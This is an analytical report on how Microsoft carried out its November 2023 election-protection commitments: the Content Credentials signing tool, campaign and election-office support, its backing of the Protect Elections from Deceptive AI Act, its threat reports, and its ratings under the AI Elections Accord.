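# Microsoft's November 2023 election protection commitments and how they were kept

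## The five steps Microsoft announced in November 2023

On 7 November 2023, Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Teresa Hutson, its corporate vice president for Technology for Fundamental Rights, published a blog post titled *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections*. In it, Microsoft promised five steps for the coming year's elections: a tool campaigns could use to sign their images and videos, a support team for campaigns, a security contact point for election offices, backing for laws against deepfakes, and authoritative election information on its search engine, Bing. Much of the package responded to the fear that 2024 would bring many deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered media that falsely show a real person saying or doing something.

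Smith and Hutson wrote that more than two billion people would have the chance to vote in nationwide elections over the next 14 months, in places including India, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. On the same day, the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), which tracks foreign influence operations, published an assessment of who might interfere. Insurance Journal reported MTAC's judgement that China, Iran and Russia would probably all try to meddle in the American race, and that Russia was the "most committed and capable threat".

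Smith and Hutson based the steps on four principles. Voters have a right to transparent and authoritative information about elections. Candidates should be able to assert that content comes from their campaign, and should have recourse when someone uses AI to distort their likeness and deceive the public. Campaigns should protect themselves from cyber threats and have affordable tools, training and support for dealing with AI. Election authorities should have the tools to run a secure and resilient election.

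These principles are broader than the steps that follow them, especially on recourse. A campaign can sign its videos to show that they are its own, but signing them does not remove fakes, and none of the five steps, as written, gave candidates a place to report one. The closest thing to recourse was Microsoft's support for a bill that Congress had not yet passed.

### The steps in order

The first step was a signing tool called Content Credentials as a Service. It uses a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group; provenance is the record of who made a piece of media, when and how, and what changed afterwards. A campaign would attach Content Credentials, a packet of cryptographically signed data, to an image or video. A viewer could then click on a pin to read the file's history, including whether AI had generated it and whether anyone had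 altered it after signing. Smith and Hutson said the service would launch "in the spring" as a private preview, a release to selected users, starting with political campaigns. They did not mention a price, but Insurance Journal reported, citing an unnamed person familiar with the plan, that candidates would get the tool free at first and that Microsoft might extend it to other groups after the American elections.

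The next step was a new "Campaign Success Team" inside Tech for Social Impact, a part of Microsoft's philanthropic arm. The team would advise campaigns on AI, on countering influence operations and on protecting the authenticity of their own content. It would also continue Microsoft's promotion of two existing security products, M365 for Campaigns and AccountGuard. *Protecting Elections and Safeguarding Democracy in the Age of AI* (Masterson, 2023), a Microsoft statement to a Senate forum, describes M365 for Campaigns as a security package at the company's lowest nonprofit price and AccountGuard as a free service that includes hardware login keys and warns customers when a state-backed hacker attacks them.

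The third step was an "Election Communications Hub" for democratic governments. It would give election authorities access to Microsoft's security and support teams in the days and weeks before a vote, for help with any major security problem. The hub also built on an earlier offering, Azure for Elections, which Microsoft provided to state and local election agencies in the United States.

On legislation, Microsoft promised to "use our voice as a company" to support legal changes against deepfakes and other harmful uses of new technology, starting with the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023). Amy Klobuchar had introduced the bill on 12 September with fellow Democrat Chris Coons and Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins. Senator Josh Hawley's office (2023) described it as a ban on using AI to generate materially deceptive content about federal candidates in political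 ads. Smith and Hutson described it in nearly the same words, adding that it made exceptions for parody, satire and newsrooms. But the bill's stated purpose is to prohibit the *distribution* of such media. That wording puts the duty on whoever spreads a fake, and not obviously on the company whose software made it.

The last step had two largely unrelated parts. First, Bing would give voters authoritative election information, so that queries about election administration "will surface reputable sites". Smith and Hutson named three new partners: the National Association of State Election Directors, whose members run American elections at state level; the Spanish news agency EFE; and Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom. Second, Microsoft promised regular MTAC reports on foreign influence, and the assessment of 7 November counted as the first.

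### What the post left out

The five steps set no numerical targets and give only one future date, the spring preview. Smith and Hutson did not say how many campaigns they hoped would sign their media, how large the Campaign Success Team would be, which countries' authorities could use the hub, how quickly "swift support" would arrive, or how often a regular report would appear. They also did not promise to report the results after the elections or to let anyone outside the company check them.

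Anyone can check whether Microsoft endorsed a bill or published a threat report. Microsoft also knows how many election offices called the hub and how many campaigns asked the support team for help, but the public can learn this only if the company or those customers disclose it.

A larger omission is that Smith and Hutson never mention Microsoft's own chatbot. Bing had included Bing Chat since February 2023, and Microsoft renamed it Copilot in the month of the announcement. The chatbot composes answers from web search results, and a voter could ask it who was standing or how to vote.

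Matt Masterson, Microsoft's director of information integrity, addressed the subject in a statement submitted to the Senate forum on 8 November, the day after the post. He warned that some AI tools do not draw on the most recent information and "may inadvertently provide voters with inaccurate information". He presented Bing Chat as an improvement because it worked from search results, displayed its sources and used outside ratings of their trustworthiness. He was also more specific than Smith and Hutson about search. He said Bing was committed to showing voters their state's own election site first when they looked for voting information, and would add a fuller election feature starting with the presidential primaries. Both commitments could be tested, but neither covered the accuracy of the chatbot's answers.

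By then Microsoft also had evidence that Bing Chat's answers about elections were often wrong. Two European nonprofits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, had been asking it about that autumn's elections in Switzerland, Bavaria and Hesse, and nearly a third of the answers they analysed contained factual errors. They shared early findings with Microsoft's German office at the start of October, a month before the post. Microsoft replied that it had corrected some of the answers.

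*Generative AI and elections* (2023), the full study by AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, was published in December and objected to the November commitments. It said the steps "focus on the use of generative AI produced by other actors" and do not deal with false information from Microsoft's own products. In *Microsoft's Bing Chat*, AlgorithmWatch's press release on the study, Helming criticized Microsoft over two of the promises. Microsoft had offered voters authoritative information through Bing, but the chatbot cited reliable sources and then misquoted them. The chatbot was also a source of false stories about candidates, even though Microsoft had offered candidates more control over how others portrayed them.

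The objection is a little too broad. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics described the signing tool as a watermarking service for AI-generated images and videos, but it was meant for campaigns to use on their own media, whether or not AI had made it. They also counted the Bing partnerships among the measures aimed at other people's AI, although Bing is a Microsoft product. According to Masterson, Microsoft also attached Content Credentials to every picture from its own image generator, Bing Image Creator. But the two groups were right about text, because Microsoft had promised to show reputable sites to people who searched without promising anything about what its chatbot might write from those sites.

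The phrase "authoritative election information on Bing" could be read to include the chatbot. Helming read it that way, which is natural, since the chatbot was part of Bing. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found that Microsoft had said little about its own generative AI products, though he noted that the Bing partnerships applied to a search engine that now includes AI output. The narrower reading, which covers only search results, fits the wording better, because surfacing a site describes what a page of links does, not a chatbot's summary.

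Within weeks, Microsoft moved towards the wider reading of its commitments, which includes Copilot. Frank Shaw, a company spokesman, responded to the study in WIRED's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Replies to Election Questions With Conspiracies, Fake Scandals*, published on 15 December 2023. He repeated the November language about safeguarding voters, candidates, campaigns and election authorities, and added that the work included "an ongoing focus" on giving Copilot users election information from authoritative sources. He also encouraged people to check those sources. From that date it is fair to judge Microsoft on Copilot too, although a commitment to focus on something is hard to break. The problem continued after the 2024 elections. In November 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* described how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools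 had repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a Senate candidate in Texas.

### The AI Elections Accord

Three months after the post, Microsoft signed the AI Elections Accord, a separate set of promises. Technology companies announced this voluntary pledge, whose full title is *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. Twenty companies signed at the start, and the conference later listed 27, including Microsoft and its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub. The accord sets out seven general goals and eight steps, which run "through 2024". Among other things, signatories agree to assess their models for risk, work toward machine-readable labels on realistic AI-made media, try to detect deceptive content on their platforms, and inform the public about how they deal with it. The accord covers convincing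 AI-generated audio, video and images that fake a candidate or election official, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. It excludes research models and products mainly for business customers. In *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, O'Brien and Swenson (2024) called the accord "largely symbolic" and noted that the companies had not committed to banning or removing deepfakes.

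The two sets of promises overlap on provenance and little else. The accord commits to public transparency, which the November post does not. The post includes the campaign team, the hub for election offices, the endorsement of a bill and the work on Bing, none of which are among the accord's eight steps. Neither covers a chatbot that writes the wrong election date, since the accord's definition of deceptive content covers only audio, video and images. The Brennan Center (2024), an American law and policy institute, criticised the accord at the time for leaving out text and for lacking benchmarks or any duty to report progress.

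Most later reviews nonetheless assessed the accord rather than Microsoft's five steps. The accord had many signatories, which let reviewers compare companies, and it drew political attention. Senator Mark Warner wrote to the companies about it in May 2024, and Warner (2026) still counted it among "some of the only meaningful interventions" in the field. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated each company against the accord's eight steps, using the companies' own reports. A good rating there does not show that anyone used Microsoft's Election Communications Hub.

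The November commitments therefore need a separate test of whether Microsoft launched each step as described, whether anyone used it, and whether it worked.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Microsoft could have released the signing tool on schedule without any campaign using it. The day after the announcement, Insurance Journal said it was unclear how widely the tool would be used and noted that Microsoft had also offered politicians a way to authenticate their content in 2020. Even if campaigns had signed every video, voters might not have noticed the pin. Microsoft announced its support for legislation in a few sentences of a blog post, but that step would succeed only if a law passed. Bing already had more than 45 million users in the European Union alone, so the doubt there is about the answers they received.

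## Content Credentials: the signing tool offered to campaigns

Microsoft released its signing tool roughly when promised. Whether the tool could help a campaign depends on how Content Credentials work and what happens to them when other people copy and repost the signed file.

### How a credential is made and checked

A credential starts as a manifest, C2PA's term for a list of statements about a file. The manifest can record the camera or software that produced the file, the date, and whether AI generated or edited any part of it. It also identifies whoever makes these statements. The signing software then computes a hash of the image, a short string of characters derived from the image data, and writes it into the manifest. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, so the hash identifies one exact version of the image.

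The signer then signs the manifest with a private cryptographic key that only they should hold. A certificate from an outside authority ties that key to the signer's name. According to Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media*, C2PA relies on X.509 certificates, which web browsers also use to confirm a site's identity. The signed manifest goes into the file with the picture.

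*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft staff, describes how a viewer's software checks a signed image. The software looks for a signed manifest in the file. If it finds one, it tests the signature and confirms that the signer's certificate is valid and on a list of trusted signers. It also recomputes the image's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If all of these checks succeed, nobody has changed the picture or the statements attached to it since they were signed.

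A valid signature doesn't make the signed statements true. A campaign could sign a staged photo, and it would pass every check. The viewer learns who vouches for the picture and has to decide whether to believe them.

### What a viewer can learn from a signed photo

If a campaign signs a photo of its candidate speaking to a full hall, a voter who runs the original file through a checker will see the campaign's name, the date, and confirmation that the image hasn't changed since it was signed.

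Now an opponent erases half the crowd and leaves the manifest in place. The hash no longer matches, so the check fails. The voter knows that this is not the file the campaign signed, but not what changed, who changed it or whether the change matters. A copy that someone has merely resized fails in the same way. (If the campaign had cropped the photo itself with software that supports the standard, the software could have recorded the crop and signed the new version, which would pass.)

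A smarter opponent would take a screenshot of the doctored photo. The screenshot is a new file with no manifest, so the checker finds nothing. It also finds nothing if a supporter reposts the genuine photo on a site that discards metadata, if the picture is a complete fake, or if it was taken by someone who doesn't use C2PA. The voter sees the same result each time, so a missing credential doesn't show whether a picture is genuine. Young and colleagues expect most files to produce this result until the standard is more common.

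Signing has limited use against deepfakes, since whoever makes one has no reason to sign it. The tool is more useful for defending genuine images. Truepic, a company that makes software for authenticating photos, pointed to the "liar's dividend", where people dismiss real images as fake. A campaign accused of faking a crowd photo could produce the signed original.

Microsoft has been less clear about how people should treat unsigned material. Ho's *Fighting deepfakes with more transparency about AI*, a Microsoft feature from October 2024, quoted Andrew Jenks, the company's director of media provenance and the chair of C2PA, as saying that people "may become more skeptical" of material without provenance information as such information becomes easier to find. He may be right, but such scepticism would be a mistake while most genuine photos are unsigned. Young and colleagues, including Jenks,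 later treated it as a risk. They worried that genuine material would lose credibility, including footage of human rights abuses filmed by bystanders without signing tools.

Signed files can mislead too. The opponent could remove the campaign's credential from the doctored photo and re-sign the photo under another name. A careful voter would notice the wrong name, but one who only looks for the icon would not. The opponent could also paste a picture of the icon onto the image. A stolen certificate, or one in a confusingly similar name, would be harder to spot. The defence is a well-kept list of trusted signers, but C2PA launched its programme for certifying products and certificate issuers only in 2025, after the elections that Microsoft's tool was meant for.

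Young and colleagues also described the reverse attack, which makes a real event look invented. Somebody uses an AI editor to change a trivial detail in a real photo, and the editor accurately signs the result as modified with AI. The attack works if a platform reduces that record to a short "AI" label. They recommended showing viewers which part of the photo was edited and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original.

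### "Permanent record" and "watermarking"

Smith and Hutson wrote that credentials travel with the content, "creating a permanent record and context wherever it's published". This was wrong. Young and colleagues list provenance data as easy for an ordinary user to remove, and note that some social media sites remove it during upload. Users can also remove it by accident. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it to another platform removed the metadata, as did cropping.

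Nobody can change the signed statements without breaking the signature, but anyone can remove them, which leaves the voter with no signature to check.

The post also described the credentials as "digital watermarking credentials, a set of metadata", which conflates two techniques. Metadata is stored in the file alongside the picture. An invisible watermark is a pattern of slight changes to the picture itself that can survive much of the editing that would remove metadata. But a watermark holds little information, detection sometimes fails, and sophisticated attackers can remove or forge it.

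The difference matters because a watermark can help a checker recover a lost credential. It carries an identification number that the checker can use to find a stored copy of the manifest. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and fingerprints (stored summaries of an image used to find near-copies). Only 20 gave high confidence about a file's origin. In 16 of them, the file still had its manifest and the hash matched. The other four required both a watermark that led to a stored manifest and a matching image hash.

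Microsoft's 2024 descriptions of the campaign tool mention attached metadata but not a watermark. This suggests that if a campaign photo lost its credential, there was no reliable way to recover it.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Offering to Help U.S. Politicians Crack Down on Deepfakes* (2023) repeated both claims, referring to "watermark credentials" and a permanent record. The same wording may explain why AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics thought the tool was a watermarking service. When Microsoft announced the tool's expansion in April 2024, it used neither phrase and said that credentials alone were "not a panacea". The Decoder's *Microsoft rolls out authentication tools to combat AI-powered election disinformation*, which covered that announcement, noted that metadata is easy to remove.

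### What Microsoft delivered in 2024

On 22 April 2024, Microsoft's *Expanding our Content Integrity tools to support global elections* announced that the private preview was opening to political parties and campaigns in the European Union and to news organisations around the world. American campaigns already had access. Microsoft therefore met the spring date it had promised. It had changed the name from Content Credentials as a Service to Content Integrity tools, and it offered them free through 2024.

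Microsoft offered three tools. Campaigns, newsrooms and election officials could use a private web application to add credentials to their own media. A private phone app, which Microsoft developed with Truepic, added credentials to photos, video and audio as they were recorded. Anybody could use the third tool, a public website, to check a file for credentials. In its reply to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, Microsoft (2024) called the web application Content Integrity Certify and the website Content Integrity Check.

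The phone app went beyond the November promise. When a campaign signs an old file through a web page, the credential can only record what the campaign says about the file's past. An app that signs at the moment of capture gives the campaign less opportunity to make up that history. Young and colleagues say phones are also better suited to this than ordinary computers, because a computer's owner can usually alter any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Microsoft and Truepic had already worked together to document damage to cultural sites in Ukraine, and Ho traced the Content Integrity tools to a prototype that photographers used there.

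Microsoft announced the app in April, but it is unclear when campaigns could first install it. Smith told senators on 18 September that the app had launched for Android and Apple devices (*Securing US Elections from Nation-State Adversaries*, 2024). By then the European and British elections were over, and the American election was 48 days away.

Microsoft opened the tool to more groups than it had promised. Within six months, newsrooms and election authorities could apply as well as campaigns. But the April announcement invited requests from parties only in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. It left out parties in India, the first country Smith and Hutson named when they described the coming elections. European parties got access about six weeks before the June elections, which is late for a campaign to change how it handles every photo and video.

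The clickable pin was harder to deliver because a credential is invisible by itself, as Ho explained, and software has to read it and display the icon. Microsoft offered its checking site and a browser extension, but a voter would have to be suspicious or at least curious already to use either one. Everyone else would see the pin only if the social network chose to show it.

### Microsoft's image generators and LinkedIn

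Microsoft also controlled image generators that could add credentials and a social network that could show them. Smith testified that by September 2024 the company was adding credentials to all images from Bing Image Creator, Designer, Copilot, and the image generation tools it sold to businesses through Azure OpenAI. Ho also listed Paint. Microsoft had also begun testing a display in Word that would show readers the credentials of images in a document.

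These credentials disclose that a picture came from AI, whereas the ones a campaign attaches are meant to show that a picture came from its own staff. The disclosure helps when people share an AI image without meaning to deceive, but someone who does mean to deceive can strip it out or use an open-source generator that never adds it.

LinkedIn began labelling images and videos with C2PA metadata in 2024. The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) described a "Cr" icon that members could click to trace where AI-made media came from and how it was edited. The labels appeared first in the main feed, and Microsoft told Warner that it would work to extend them to other parts of the site, including ads.

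Outside tests a year later found that the system often failed. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight, including LinkedIn, removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video was not real, and it put the notice in a description that viewers had to click to open. LinkedIn, which had said in 2024 that it would use the standard to label AI-generated video, declined to comment on the record.

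Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content*, an audit from the same month, tested 516 posts rather than one clip. Over three weeks, Indicator published AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, or about a third. Pinterest did best on images, at 55%.

LinkedIn then improved. In March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest tied for first place, each labelling 67%. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from IPTC, the press industry body that maintains a widely used photo metadata standard, reported that LinkedIn recognised everything from Google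 and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. This was because Meta marked its images with IPTC's metadata and LinkedIn read only C2PA's. By spring 2026, LinkedIn was reliably doing what Microsoft had said it would do, at least for the AI files in this audit that had Content Credentials.

Microsoft's own demonstration fits this. Young and colleagues made an image with Microsoft Designer in February 2026 and showed how five social networks displayed it. LinkedIn displayed the icon automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the label appeared after the uploader chose to disclose the use of AI.

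These tests all used AI-generated media, so none of them checked whether a real photo signed by a campaign would reach voters with the campaign's name attached. A label also doesn't show that the credential survived, because a platform can read the credential at upload, display an icon, and remove the credential from the copy people download. Given what the Post found a year later, I expect signed campaign photos did badly on most platforms in 2024, but nobody seems to have measured it.

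Young and colleagues recommended that platforms let users download the complete manifest. The Decoder said in *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably yet* that it was unclear whether Microsoft would follow its own study's recommendations. From January 2027, a California law will require large platforms to keep provenance data that meets widely adopted standards, as far as this is technically feasible.

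### Who used the tool, and what became of it

Microsoft appears never to have published the number of campaigns or election offices that used the signing tool. The closest it came was Ho's statement, a month before the American election, that "several political, elections and media organizations" were using the tools. She named none of them and did not say how many were campaigns. Smith described the pilot in his testimony but did not say how many had joined. In the accord's progress update, Microsoft reported how many people had attended its training sessions and how many its public awareness campaigns had reached, but gave no number for the signing pilot.

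The German Marshall Fund's *The 2024 Elections Content Credentials Repository* is a public archive of signed election photos from the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the photo agency Obturador. It covers elections in several countries, including Mexico and India, but it contains news photography and does not mention Microsoft's tool. Adobe, which sells its own software for adding Content Credentials, reported in the accord's update that it had helped the American party conventions attach them to official campaign materials. A signed campaign photo from 2024 would therefore not by itself show that a campaign had used Microsoft's service.

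The tool was still in private preview in October 2024, and there is no sign that Microsoft ever opened it to everyone. The company's election announcements mentioned it less after that year. Microsoft's *Canada is Heading into a Federal Election*, written for the 2025 vote, repeated the principle that candidates should be able to assert which content is theirs. It described the security services, the hub for election offices and the plans for Bing, but not the signing tool. Microsoft's *Safeguarding the Philippine Elections with AI and Cybersecurity*, also for a 2025 election, included "secure content management for credentialing" in a list of services, which may refer to the same tool.

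Microsoft's *Navigating campaigns in the era of AI*, a web page still online in May 2026, presented Content Credentials to campaigns as a way for candidates to keep control of their content and likeness. It had no information on whether the preview was still running, who could join or what it cost now that the free period had ended. Microsoft seems not to have announced a closure or a new version for the November 2026 midterms, so it is unclear whether an American campaign could still sign a photo with the tool that year.

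## Support for campaigns, election offices and legislation

Microsoft also promised staff as well as software to help campaigns and election offices. Almost all the public information about that help comes from Microsoft itself, in four documents. The first is a letter to Senator Warner, which Hutson signed shortly before the European elections of June 2024. The second and third, both from September 2024, are Microsoft's entry in the AI Elections Accord's progress update and Smith's written testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The fourth is an email that Masterson sent to the Brennan Center on 22 January 2025, which the Brennan Center (2025) published with its review of the accord.

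### The Campaign Success Team

The team existed by the time Hutson wrote to Warner, and campaigns could contact it through a Microsoft web page. She said its services were free wherever the law allowed. Microsoft seems never to have disclosed how many people worked on the team, how many campaigns contacted it, or what they asked for.

Soon after signing the accord, Microsoft staff began holding training sessions for parties and candidates on how deceptive AI might target them and how they could respond. Hutson forecast hundreds of sessions on four continents by the American election, with nearly 1,000 participants. By September, Microsoft reported more than 150 sessions in 23 countries, with more than 4,700 participants.

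Microsoft had reached almost five times the expected number of people with seven weeks left before the election. The forecast implied meetings of five people at most, but the sessions held by September averaged about 31. Some were large events, since Smith's count included training at both American party conventions. The forecast and the result may also have counted different kinds of participant.

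In a January 2025 email, Masterson reported "hundreds of trainings in 20+ countries to over three thousand participants". That was more sessions than the September figure, but fewer participants. He may have counted only parties and campaigns, while the September figure covered "political stakeholders", which could include election officials. Both participant figures are well above the forecast, but the final total is unclear.

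The sessions fit the November promise to advise campaigns on AI, but Microsoft described them as work under the accord and did not say which ones the Campaign Success Team ran. Attendance is also weak evidence of whether a campaign that later faced a deepfake got useful help.

The better evidence of practical help concerns Microsoft's older security products, which the team was supposed to promote. Smith told senators that in June 2024 an Iranian group had broken into a political operative's personal account and used it to send a phishing email to someone on a presidential campaign. Microsoft's software blocked the email, and the company warned the operative and the campaign. This is Microsoft's own account, but it describes a specific attack and the company's response. Smith also said that AccountGuard protected more than 5.4 million mailboxes. That figure covers many kinds of high-risk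 users worldwide, so it doesn't show how many campaigns had signed up.

### The reporting portal and the awareness campaign

In February 2024 Microsoft added a website where candidates in national or federal elections could report deepfakes of themselves at any hour, which the November post had not included. Other people could use it to report AI-generated falsehoods about how, when or where to vote.

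The portal only covered material on Microsoft's own consumer services. A candidate could report a fake on LinkedIn, but had to ask X or TikTok to act on copies spreading there. In the progress update, Microsoft said the portal let it "respond rapidly", but it gave no response times. It also appears never to have published how many reports it received, how many it upheld or how much content it removed, so outsiders cannot tell how much the portal was used.

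Microsoft disclosed more about its advertising. Under the accord, it ran a public awareness campaign called "Check, Recheck, Vote" in the European Union, Britain and the United States to warn voters about deepfakes and direct them to official information. By September 2024, it reported reaching more than 350 million people outside the United States, with almost three million engagements, a rate of just under 0.9%. In the United States, where the campaign had only just begun, it reported reaching six million people, with 30,000 engagements, a rate of 0.5%.

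The reach figure is hard to take literally. Smith named campaigns in the EU, France and the UK, and the EU and UK together have only a little over 500 million inhabitants, including children. Microsoft may have counted the same person more than once. Reach also doesn't show that anyone read the message or became better at spotting fakes, and an engagement could be as little as a click. Microsoft reported no test comparing people who had seen the campaign with similar people who hadn't, which it would have needed to find out whether the campaign worked.

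According to Masterson's email, the American campaign's adverts were displayed more than 30 million times and led to more than 20,000 visits to official election websites, or roughly one visit for every 1,500 displays. That is a small return, but voters who opened an official site had at least found a reliable source.

### The Election Communications Hub

Microsoft gave less evidence for the hub. In her letter, Hutson said that Microsoft "has created" Election Communications Hubs and described them in almost the same words she and Smith had used to promise a single hub. She did not name a country that had used a hub or describe a problem a hub had solved. Microsoft's entry in the progress update, Smith's testimony and Masterson's email did not mention the hubs.

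Smith did describe similar services. The older Azure for Elections offered security reviews of voter registration databases and information sites, along with Microsoft's highest level of support during election week. He said it had helped more than half of American states review their systems since 2018. Microsoft was also setting up a situation room for the November election, where staff would handle urgent problems and stay in touch with their counterparts at other companies. The distinction between these services and the hub may not have mattered to an election office that needed help, but it means that the record of Azure for Elections can't be credited to the hub.

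Microsoft also gave election officials help that it hadn't promised in November. Its staff took part in an Arizona exercise on the risks of deceptive AI. With OpenAI, it paid for a course on AI by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports elections. Masterson said the course had reached the national election bodies of 26 countries by January 2025, and that training for about 40 more was planned for the next six months. Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, is one of the few named users of Content Credentials. According to Masterson, Fontes began using them on information from his office after the 2024 election and was the first chief election official in any state to do so.

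### The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act

Microsoft endorsed the bill on the day it promised to, and the endorsement is easy to confirm from sources outside the company. Getting the bill through the Senate was harder.

In May 2024 the Rules Committee approved the bill by nine votes to two, according to *Senate Committee Passes Three Bills to Safeguard Elections from AI*, from Senator Amy Klobuchar's office. The committee sent an amended version to the full Senate on 15 May. On 31 July, Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024), in the Congressional Record, shows that she listed Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Salesforce among the bill's supporters. She said these companies wanted a law requiring them to take deepfakes down. The bill would also let a candidate sue whoever made or spread the fake.

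Deb Fischer, a Republican from Nebraska, ended the attempt by objecting. She said she shared the concern about deepfakes but considered the bill too broad. She argued that it would cover political ads made with ordinary photo and video editing programs, and that its vague terms would discourage lawful speech. Klobuchar replied that lawyers from both parties had drafted the bill narrowly enough to satisfy the Constitution.

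The bill's exceptions for parody, satire and news only partly answer Fischer, who also complained about which editing tools the bill would cover. The bill applies only to "materially deceptive" media, so brightening a photo would not violate it. But a campaign might have to argue in court about whether a more substantial edit was deceptive, and the prospect of a lawsuit could make the campaign cautious.

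In his September testimony, Smith urged Congress to pass the bill. He also asked for a federal law against deepfake fraud and a requirement that AI companies label synthetic content. The labelling rule would have applied to Microsoft, which already labelled most of its AI images.

The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Klobuchar, Hawley and three other senators reintroduced it on 31 March as U.S. Congress' *S. 1213* (2025), and it went back to the Rules Committee. The Senate had taken no further action by June 2026. In July, two Democratic lawmakers reintroduced a separate ban on deceptive AI campaign ads, according to IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026).

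Microsoft had promised only to speak in support of legislation, and it did so at least twice. Its public statements don't show whether it put serious lobbying effort into the bill.

### The threat reports

Outsiders can most easily check the reports from MTAC, Microsoft's threat analysis team. It published at least four on the election before the American vote, the first in November 2023 and others in April, August and September 2024. The gaps between them shrank from five months to under six weeks as the election approached, which fits a reasonable reading of the commitment to "regular" reports.

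Some of the reports' subjects also appear in government findings. Smith said MTAC had been following a Russian operation known as Doppelganger since 2022. In September 2024 the U.S. Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a covert Russian influence campaign and released details of Doppelganger's projects aimed at Americans. The announcement doesn't confirm all of MTAC's judgements, but no outside body provided as much support for the figures on training or the hub.

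Smith used MTAC's work to brief the Senate committee on 18 September. He testified that Russia was working against Kamala Harris and Iran against Donald Trump, while China was stirring up division without a clear favourite. The Hill's *Microsoft president says election has become 'Iran vs. Trump'* quoted his summary, "Iran versus Trump and Russia versus Harris". He also told senators that the most dangerous moment would come 48 hours before the election, according to Peoples Gazette's *Microsoft warns U.S. authorities of foreign threats to undermine presidential election* (2024). He based this on Slovakia's election the year before.

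His testimony on AI was more surprising, given how much of the November package was about deepfakes. He wrote that AI had so far been "less impactful than many had feared", although Microsoft had detected many cases of foreign governments using it. Microsoft sells AI and so has an interest in saying this, but the Brennan Center, which does not, also found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of a major election in 2024.

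The fakes Smith described in most detail were staged videos from a Russian group that Microsoft calls Storm-1516. One showed supposed Harris supporters attacking a Trump supporter and received at least five million impressions. Another falsely accused Harris of a hit-and-run and reportedly had more than two million views in a week. Videos staged with actors aren't deepfakes, so neither the reporting portal nor the Senate bill would have covered them. The threat reports could at least expose such videos, so they are more useful against this kind of fake than most of the other steps.

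### After the 2024 elections

Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a review of how the five commitments turned out. The closest thing to one is Masterson's email, which he wrote because the Brennan Center had asked about the accord. In October 2026, the newest post on Microsoft's *Defending Democracy Program* page, which collects its blog posts on the subject, was from May 2024. By itself, this is weak evidence that no review exists, because the page also omits the August 2024 threat report, which appeared on the same blog.

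Some of the services continued. Microsoft was still describing the hub to Canadian readers before Canada's 2025 election. In May 2026, its web page for campaigns still offered AI workshops, M365 for Campaigns and AccountGuard, with a link for contacting the Campaign Success Team. The page doesn't show how many staff supported these services. Microsoft appears not to have announced a new set of commitments for the 2026 midterms.

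The accord's steps ran only through 2024. In June 2026, Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* asked technology companies to commit to the accord for future elections and to publish periodic transparency reports. The letter argued that "policies are not enough" without effective implementation.

### The Brennan Center's ratings

The most systematic outside assessment is the Brennan Center's review of 13 February 2025. The Center rated all 27 signatories on the accord's eight commitments, using three rounds of reporting: the replies to Warner, the September 2024 progress update, and replies to the Center's own request in December 2024. Microsoft was one of only six companies that responded in all three, along with ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, OpenAI and TikTok.

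The Brennan Center's composite score used the best rating a company had received for each commitment in any round. Based on the individual ratings (Brennan Center, 2025), Microsoft's composite was six commitments met, one partially met and one not met.

| Accord commitment | Letter to Warner | Progress update | January email | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop technology against deceptive content | Met | Met | Partial | Met |
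| Assess AI models for risk | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Detect deceptive content | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| Respond to deceptive content | Met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Cooperate across the industry | Met | Met | Partial | Met |
| Be transparent with the public | Partial | Not met | Not met | Partial |
| Engage civil society and experts | Met | Partial | Met | Met |
| Raise public awareness | Met | Met | Met | Met |

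This is a good score, but it is based on what Microsoft disclosed. In the appendix to *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center explained that it assumed good faith, accepted companies' claims as true and did not check them against outside information. "Not met" could also mean that a company had provided no information. Microsoft received that rating for assessing its models because it never mentioned any risk evaluations, though it may have carried some out.

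The Center rated each reply on its own contents, so the table shows Microsoft meeting six commitments in its letter, four in the progress update and two in the email. The count fell because Masterson was sending "additional information" and didn't repeat everything in Hutson's letter, not because Microsoft had abandoned four commitments in eight months.

LinkedIn had signed the accord separately, so the Center counted material from Microsoft's letter and email only where it mentioned LinkedIn by name, although Microsoft had said it was answering for its subsidiaries too. The Center rated two of LinkedIn's commitments as met, one as partially met and five as not met.

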